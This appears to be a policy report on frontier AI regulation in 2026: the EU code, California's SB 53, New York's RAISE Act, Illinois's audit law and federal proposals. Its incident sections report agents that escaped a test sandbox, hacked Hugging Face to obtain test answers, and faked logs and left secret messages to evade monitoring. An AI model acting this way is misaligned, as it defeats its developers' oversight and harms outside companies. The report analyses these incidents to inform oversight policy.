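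The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Code has signatories manage risk and report incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is only a means of complying with the Act, so it probably cannot extend the Commission's powers to activity the Act exempts. If the lawyers are right, the EU could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model but not for losing control of it before release. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would let regulators observe models before release but would not by itself give them power to act at that stage.

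There is little public evidence of how signatories have met the rule on outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used external evaluations in their pre-release risk assessments, but evaluators often get only limited access to the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's rule with the outside testing of eight developers' models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. Such comparisons depend on what developers disclose. A company that skipped outside testing because it judged its model "similarly safe", or because it found no qualified evaluator, must explain this to the AI Office but can leave it out of its public summary.

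## The disclosure laws of California and New York

Unlike the European code, California's SB 53 lets developers decide whether to use outside testers. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, drawing on the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's working group.

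California's law relies on publicity to influence how companies behave. Committee staff at the California Assembly described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability" and noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

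New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so all the evidence from the first year comes from California.

### What developers must publish

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include thresholds, safeguards, security, the use of national and international standards, responses to critical safety incidents, and how the company ensures that its staff follow the framework. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer with a weak approach can meet that requirement by describing that approach accurately, but it must then comply with what it has written.

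A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to give only basic facts in its transparency report, such as the model's release date, its languages and a way to contact the company. It does not have to include the summary of risk assessments required of larger developers. Developers of any size can put the information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

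A company must publish this report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending a model to an outside evaluator or using it inside the company doesn't count. A developer could therefore have its staff and AI agents work with a powerful new model for months before it had to publish anything about that model.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misstating whether they are complying with their frameworks. These rules cover blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

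### What SB 53 requires on outside evaluators

SB 53 mentions third-party assessors in two clauses. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing the model.

Neither clause requires a developer to use outside assessors. A company could probably comply with both by stating in its framework that it doesn't use them and in each transparency report that none took part. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European code's rules on evaluators' qualifications, independence, access and time. One company might give a specialist team a month with an unrestricted model, while another might give a consultant an afternoon with the public version. Both could report outside involvement,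 although a truthful account of its "extent" should reveal the difference.

The clauses have more force when a company chooses to make a commitment in its framework. If it commits to outside testing before every major release, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can drop the commitment by changing the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change.

### Reports that only the state sees

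Under California's SB 53, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries, and the office must restrict access to staff who need the information. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries.

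*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to make fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the framework to cover internal risks, so a company would find it hard to skip assessment altogether but could still do a superficial one. The paper also argues that information about unreleased models matters most for national security, yet may never reach the federal officials who could act on it.

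California's incident report form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

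SB 53 protects covered employees who report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who report it to journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A large developer must send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and must share the disclosures with its directors every quarter, except any that accuse them.

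In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible for protection. The final text protects only staff who handle the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across a suppressed test result while doing other work would therefore have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

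Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law classifies as "large". SB 1047 would have allowed fines at least ten times as high for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law but face no fines for violating them.

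### New York's RAISE Act and its lost audit clause

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The version the legislature passed in June was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, and eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

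| | California's SB 53 | New York's bill in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Restricted only by the developer's own framework | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $30 million |

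New York's governors can negotiate changes, called chapter amendments, to a bill that has already passed. Governor Kathy Hochul often does so, according to the policy firm MultiState. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January. They limited the law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and postponed its start to 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Arnold and Llerena found that New York now defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California. New York still has a shorter deadline and no whistleblower protection, among other differences.

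Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act requires third-party audits. While the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, eWeek listed them among its requirements. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* also described an independent review with results open to the public. But BillTrack50's summary and the *Guide to the RAISE Act* mention only an annual review of the safety protocol, which, according to the guide, the developer conducts.

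Lawmakers probably removed the audit requirement between March and June 2025, before either chamber's final vote and months before Hochul negotiated her changes. The bill she signed carried the suffix "B", which in New York marks a second amended version, and the two articles may have repeated a requirement from an earlier version. The Reason Foundation's account is unreliable on at least one other point, since it gives the casualty threshold as 100 million people instead of 100.

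It is harder to establish why they removed it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) mentions that big technology firms spent millions of dollars on lobbying, but against the bill as a whole. Practical doubts may also have played a part. That summer, California legislators were postponing their own audit requirement until 2030 because there were so few auditors.

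### The first alleged breach

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions once the model reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

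OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model, Nolan reported.

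The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both documents, which is how a disclosure law is meant to work. But publication could not settle the dispute, because OpenAI had written the ambiguous promise, interpreted it and run the tests for autonomy. Outsiders could question whether the safety report clarified the framework or quietly changed it, but they could not independently check how autonomous the model had been before release. A compliance auditor with access to the test records could have checked this, and might have asked OpenAI to fix the wording before it led to a dispute.

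Nolan wrote that the case might become the first test of the law and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. Fines that large would require more than one violation. Six months later, on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

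### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Bauer-Kahan's committee held that hearing because of a much more serious incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. As far as is publicly known, nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

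KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Researchers whom OpenAI later allowed to investigate counted about 700 agents in the attack.

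Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this depends on four categories of critical safety incident.

| Reportable event | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No deaths and limited financial damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
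| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The fourth category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running a test designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this part of the definition was arguably met, because the test was not meant to produce deception or an attack on a real company. KQED read the exception too broadly when it described the law as expressly excluding this kind of test.

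They were less sure in July that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. That evidence came in late August, when researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research published their findings. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to defeat a developer's monitoring.

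The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with no injuries and limited losses is far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. But there is a reasonable case that such an incident could qualify. A cyberattack without human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The reporting rule requires evidence that the risk has grown, which an incident can provide without causing a disaster.

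California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence of deception, but a spokesperson for the office later defended the rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to catch every security failure at an AI developer.

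An agency often can't tell whether an incident is trivial until somebody reports it, although a state office could waste a lot of time on trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena object that the rule makes companies establish deception and increased risk before they have to provide the information that would reveal either. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest brief initial notices, periodic reports for less urgent cases and strong confidentiality.

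The state might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because OpenAI could have met the requirement with a date and a few sentences. Its voluntary account went further. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may well be right, since that bill's reporting rule included critical failures of technical controls even without any injury, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the failure raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks would bring the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

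### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His best-known AI case at the time was an investigation of xAI over non-consensual sexual images, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Other states also pressed for answers, including a coalition of 15 described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

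On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 covers similar allegations when the policy is a frontier AI framework and the statements concern catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause provides only for fines. The older laws let Bonta ask a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, which may be why he cited them on the title page.

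In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that had not been made public through California's reporting system. He accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop asked OpenAI to respond to these allegations, but its report on the suit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), did not include a response.

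### Whether disclosure alone disciplines companies

Some evidence suggests that published commitments influence what companies do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. SB 53 gives a company a legal reason to act when a model crosses a threshold in the company's own framework. But OpenAI made this decision within weeks of a very public failure, so it is impossible to tell how much the law contributed.

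Companies also revealed incidents that the law apparently did not require them to report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own soon after OpenAI did. But voluntary disclosure is incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A disclosure law should remove that disadvantage, but SB 53 can do so only for the incidents it covers.

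The record on frameworks is also discouraging. In July, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Some of these changes may predate SB 53, but the law would have allowed them if the companies published the revised frameworks and gave reasons. Publicity can embarrass a company that lowers its standards, but the embarrassment is easier to bear when its main competitors lower theirs too.

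In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53's purpose as producing evidence for better policy later, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. By that standard, they call the law a "critical first step". They also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on choices the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

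That is a more realistic aim than trying to discipline developers through disclosure alone. In the year's two main disputes, published documents gave outsiders grounds for suspicion, but OpenAI held the evidence that could resolve them. Bonta has had to seek it through subpoenas and a lawsuit. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood conditional access to some of it. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

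## Illinois: the first law to require yearly audits

In 2026 Illinois legislators adopted most of California's disclosure law and added a requirement for a yearly outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds as SB 53 for training compute, revenue and catastrophic risk. Where California and New York differ, Illinois generally chose the stricter rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It adopted California's whistleblower protections, along with New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. But it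 also kept California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so an escape like the one at OpenAI, which injured nobody, would lead to the same argument in Illinois about whether the company had to report it.

The duties on registration, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives 2028 as the start of the whole law, but a large developer that waited until then would miss a year of filings.

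### The audit clause

The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's framework, transparency reports, summaries to the state about the risks of internal use, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would not have to check whether the company reported an incident on time. The auditor would look at incidents mainly through the framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

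The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The company passes if it has "substantially complied", which leaves room for small lapses, and the report only has to describe "material deviations". The Act does not define any of these terms.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore do the audit without a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the clause does not stop it from switching to a more lenient firm the following year.

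The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to a model. An auditor who wanted either would have to negotiate for it or argue that generally accepted auditing standards require it.

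The report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the names of those who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed;
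- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. As in California, the developer may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, if it describes what it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in deployment, plus five years.

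### A first audit, from registration to publication

A hypothetical company earned $2 billion in 2026 and has trained a model above the compute threshold. Its framework contains the promise quoted earlier, "We test for bioweapons assistance before release."

By 1 January 2027, the company must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three points of contact and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The company also pays its share of the cost of administering the Act. If it doesn't file, the agency can fine it $1,000 a day. During 2027, the company publishes a transparency report with each new model. Illinois doesn't yet require a framework, although California does, and nobody audits the company.

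Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use this time for a trial audit. That could uncover problems early, and developers would not have to publish the results.

Under Illinois law, the company's duties to follow a published framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started that day would have almost nothing to examine, and the Act does not specify what period an audit must cover. The company might instead hire an auditor in March, release a new model in May and receive the report on 1 September.

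The auditor reads the test records at the company's offices and finds that staff finished the bioweapons test two days after the May release. The auditor concludes that the company substantially complied, but lists the late test as a material deviation. The report includes the company's explanation that managers moved the launch forward, and recommends making it impossible to release a model until the safety team has signed off.

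The company now has until 1 October to publish its summary and the redacted report. It blacks out the test questions, explaining that publishing them would endanger the public. It would be much harder to justify hiding that the test was late. The attorney general could then sue, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. A bad audit report carries no penalty of its own and cannot delay the company's next model.

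The timetable could easily slip, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The 30 days begin only when the company receives the report, so a slow audit could delay the first published findings until 2029.

A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty applies. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and would have to retain an auditor from 1 April.

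### A weak framework can pass

The invented company deviated from its framework only in its timing. If it had finished a very easy test the day before release, it would have kept its promise, and the auditor would have had no deviation to report. Illinois, like California, sets no minimum standard for any topic a framework must cover. SB 1047 would have required auditors to consider whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

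*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the law but accepts that it will work only if developers publish concrete commitments. It quotes one existing promise that an auditor could never find broken: "we may also solicit external expert input". The audit may even encourage this kind of wording, since companies that promise less are less likely to be found in breach.

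The centre defends the modest audit mainly on the ground that it is feasible. Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, so an auditor who judged a company's safeguards would have few accepted standards to rely on. An auditor can, however, check from records whether a test took place before a release. This is a good reason to start with compliance, but audits limited to compliance will give Illinois no outside judgement on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The centre wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for frameworks. Cooley describes AI audits as verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", but the Illinois clause requires that only to the extent that a company's framework commits it to effective measures.

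Other parts of Section 10 let the audit do somewhat more than check whether a developer kept its promises. A large developer must publish a summary of the results of its risk assessments, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who can read the full results could catch a company that found its model gave dangerous help and then published a reassuring summary. The company could still release the model under a weak framework, but it would have to report its findings honestly. Because the audit also assesses internal controls, an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch, even if the framework never promised that power. DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so the scope of this assessment depends largely on how broadly auditors read the term.

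### What the state can see

DLA Piper also notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. If the attorney general or the agency asks for the report, the company can make the same redactions as in the public version.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, was the first full draft of the bill. It would have let officials see much more of the report, with only the redactions that federal law required. Eight days later, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that removed this right, made the rules for auditors stricter and gave companies more time.

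| | Draft of 11 May | Draft of 19 May and final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None specified | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties | No rule | Neither side may have an interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings |
| What the auditor must report | Any noncompliance identified | Material deviations |
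| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after receipt |
| What officials can see on request | Everything except what federal law protects | The report with the company's redactions |

Some of these changes answered a complaint from State Senator John Curran, a Republican, who told a committee that he saw nothing to prevent "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The news site Capitol Wolf reported that the emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans all recommended or requested amendments. It is unclear which of them, if any, wanted officials to see less.

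Limiting what the state receives could reduce the risk that an official leaks an audit report or a hacker steals it. It could also encourage companies to be open with their auditors, since a company may hold back if it expects the attorney general to read every page. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court.

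The Act also requires redactions to be "necessary" for one of the permitted reasons. A company that blacked out a finding merely because it was embarrassing would risk a fine for publishing a document that does not comply. However, officials who have seen only the redacted version may not be able to tell whether a redaction was necessary. They could challenge a suspicious-looking one, but a company that described its redactions plausibly could hide a good deal.

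The law exempts any unredacted copy that the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some full reports. A company could hand one over voluntarily. Otherwise the attorney general would probably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, as California's attorney general has had to do with OpenAI's records. The requirement to keep the full report ensures that it will still exist then. The EU's AI Office has much better access, since it receives companies' own risk reports almost unredacted.

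### The vote and the trade groups' objections

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, and the House passed it unanimously later that month, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. In a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and saw the three states' laws as the beginnings of a national framework. AI safety experts interviewed for WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* expected the law to become the country's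 leading check on major AI companies' power. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

Trade groups representing other technology companies opposed the audit clause to the end. On 2 June, the trade association NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Failing that, it asked him to send the bill back to legislators without the audit clause, which Illinois governors can do through an amendatory veto. NetChoice argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or face fines of up to $3 million. Nobody had written generally accepted standards for auditing frontier model safety, and the bill did not assign anyone to write them.

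Three days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a similar argument in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) and proposed an alternative. Virginia had told a state department to study whether measurable standards for AI risk exist, whether independent bodies could assess systems against them, whether the state could license those bodies, and what overseeing them would cost. CCIA wanted Illinois to answer such questions before requiring audits and warned that audits could otherwise become "process for process's sake".

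The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law will encourage people to develop standards and expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the preparation time at about a year and a half.

The centre is probably right that a deadline will help, because few firms will build an auditing practice before anyone has to hire them. A study like Virginia's could show that the profession was too small without enlarging it. But Bos identified a real gap in the Illinois law, which leaves the content of "best practices" to whoever defines them first, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency write binding rules for auditors. The centre proposes that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The European code makes an exception for companies that search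 early and find no qualified outside evaluator. The Act makes no such exception for auditors, so a company that could not find one would be relying on the attorney general not to sue.

TechNet, another trade group, still objected after the amendments of 19 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol Wolf reported. That criticism fits an adequacy assessment better than most of this audit, because an auditor does not need a theory of AI safety to see that a company skipped a test. It applies more to assessing internal controls and deciding which deviations are material.

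The Consumer Technology Association (2026) raised different problems in a letter to Edly-Allen. It complained that the bill applied the same duties to models whether or not they posed a foreseeable risk of catastrophe, offered companies no clear safe harbour, and left liability unclear when other people modified a model. The final Act is less clear about modified models than the draft of 19 May, because it omits the draft's statement that the original developer of a frontier model would not count as the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person created from it.

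### Harm to innovation and "picking winners"

Bos also argued that the audits would hurt innovation. Money spent on compliance would not go into research, uncertainty about the rules would deter investors, and startups would suffer more than large companies. Researchers and companies would move to states with lighter regulation.

Most of this applies weakly to an audit rule that starts at $500 million in annual revenue. A startup below that level does not need an auditor, and a company that only builds products on other developers' models has no duties under the Act. The maximum fine, $3 million for repeat violations, is less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue. Leaving Chicago would not help a company much either, because it could still need an auditor. DLA Piper notes that the Act sets no minimum level of activity in Illinois, and the registration rule applies to any large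 developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state.

Other critics said the law gave the leading AI companies what they wanted and created new barriers for startups, according to *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026). Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, objected to the audit requirement but called the rest of the law "defensible" and close to California's. He also said that the major companies were essentially regulating themselves.

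Kudon has some grounds for that last remark. Anthropic helped shape the amendments, and under the final law a company writes its own framework, chooses its auditor and redacts the report. The law is less clearly a barrier to startups, at least until they become large. A fixed-cost audit would take a bigger share of the budget at a company earning $600 million than at OpenAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety staff who can prepare for one. This gives established companies an advantage over a handful of fast-growing competitors, but not over startups in general.

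### Changes that industry wants and the federal threat

The day after the signing, Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists planned to ask legislators to change the law before it took effect. Judging by the trade groups' letters, they are likely to want the audit clause removed, or delayed while the state studies it. They are also likely to want recognised standards and certification for auditors, a safe harbour, and clearer rules on modified models. Certification and clearer standards would also help the law's supporters, since the audits will be of little use if nobody trusts the auditors. Delaying the clause for another study would postpone the first evidence of whether yearly audits can work.

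The federal government could also challenge the law. Levi and colleagues note that Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may leave Illinois more exposed to such a challenge than California or New York, whose laws the federal government had not challenged at the time.

Under the Act, a company may comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's on both incident reporting and independent audits, and must be intended to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. When Pritzker signed the Act, it was the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper.

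## The FRONTIER Act and the federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal audits in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, a month before Illinois enacted its audit law. On 23 July they introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill would go further than Illinois's law by requiring an outside judgement on whether the biggest developers' safeguards are good enough. It would also stop states from making their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. President Trump had already chosen a voluntary approach in an executive order of 2 June.

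### The executive order's voluntary tests

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

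Under the order, the government is the external evaluator. Classified tests can draw on intelligence that a private auditor would never see, and a threshold based on measured capability can catch a dangerous model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But the tests do not cover biological weapons, companies do not have to publish anything, and the order expressly avoids creating a licence or permit requirement. Voluntary testing also predated the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as companies that had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

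Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May. He called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

### From the June draft to the July bill

The Great American AI Act draft was 269 pages long and also dealt with jobs, education and research. It defined a single review by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) that combined a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). These reviews would have taken place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have protected whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*).

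Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the House Democrats' commission on AI found it inadequate. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

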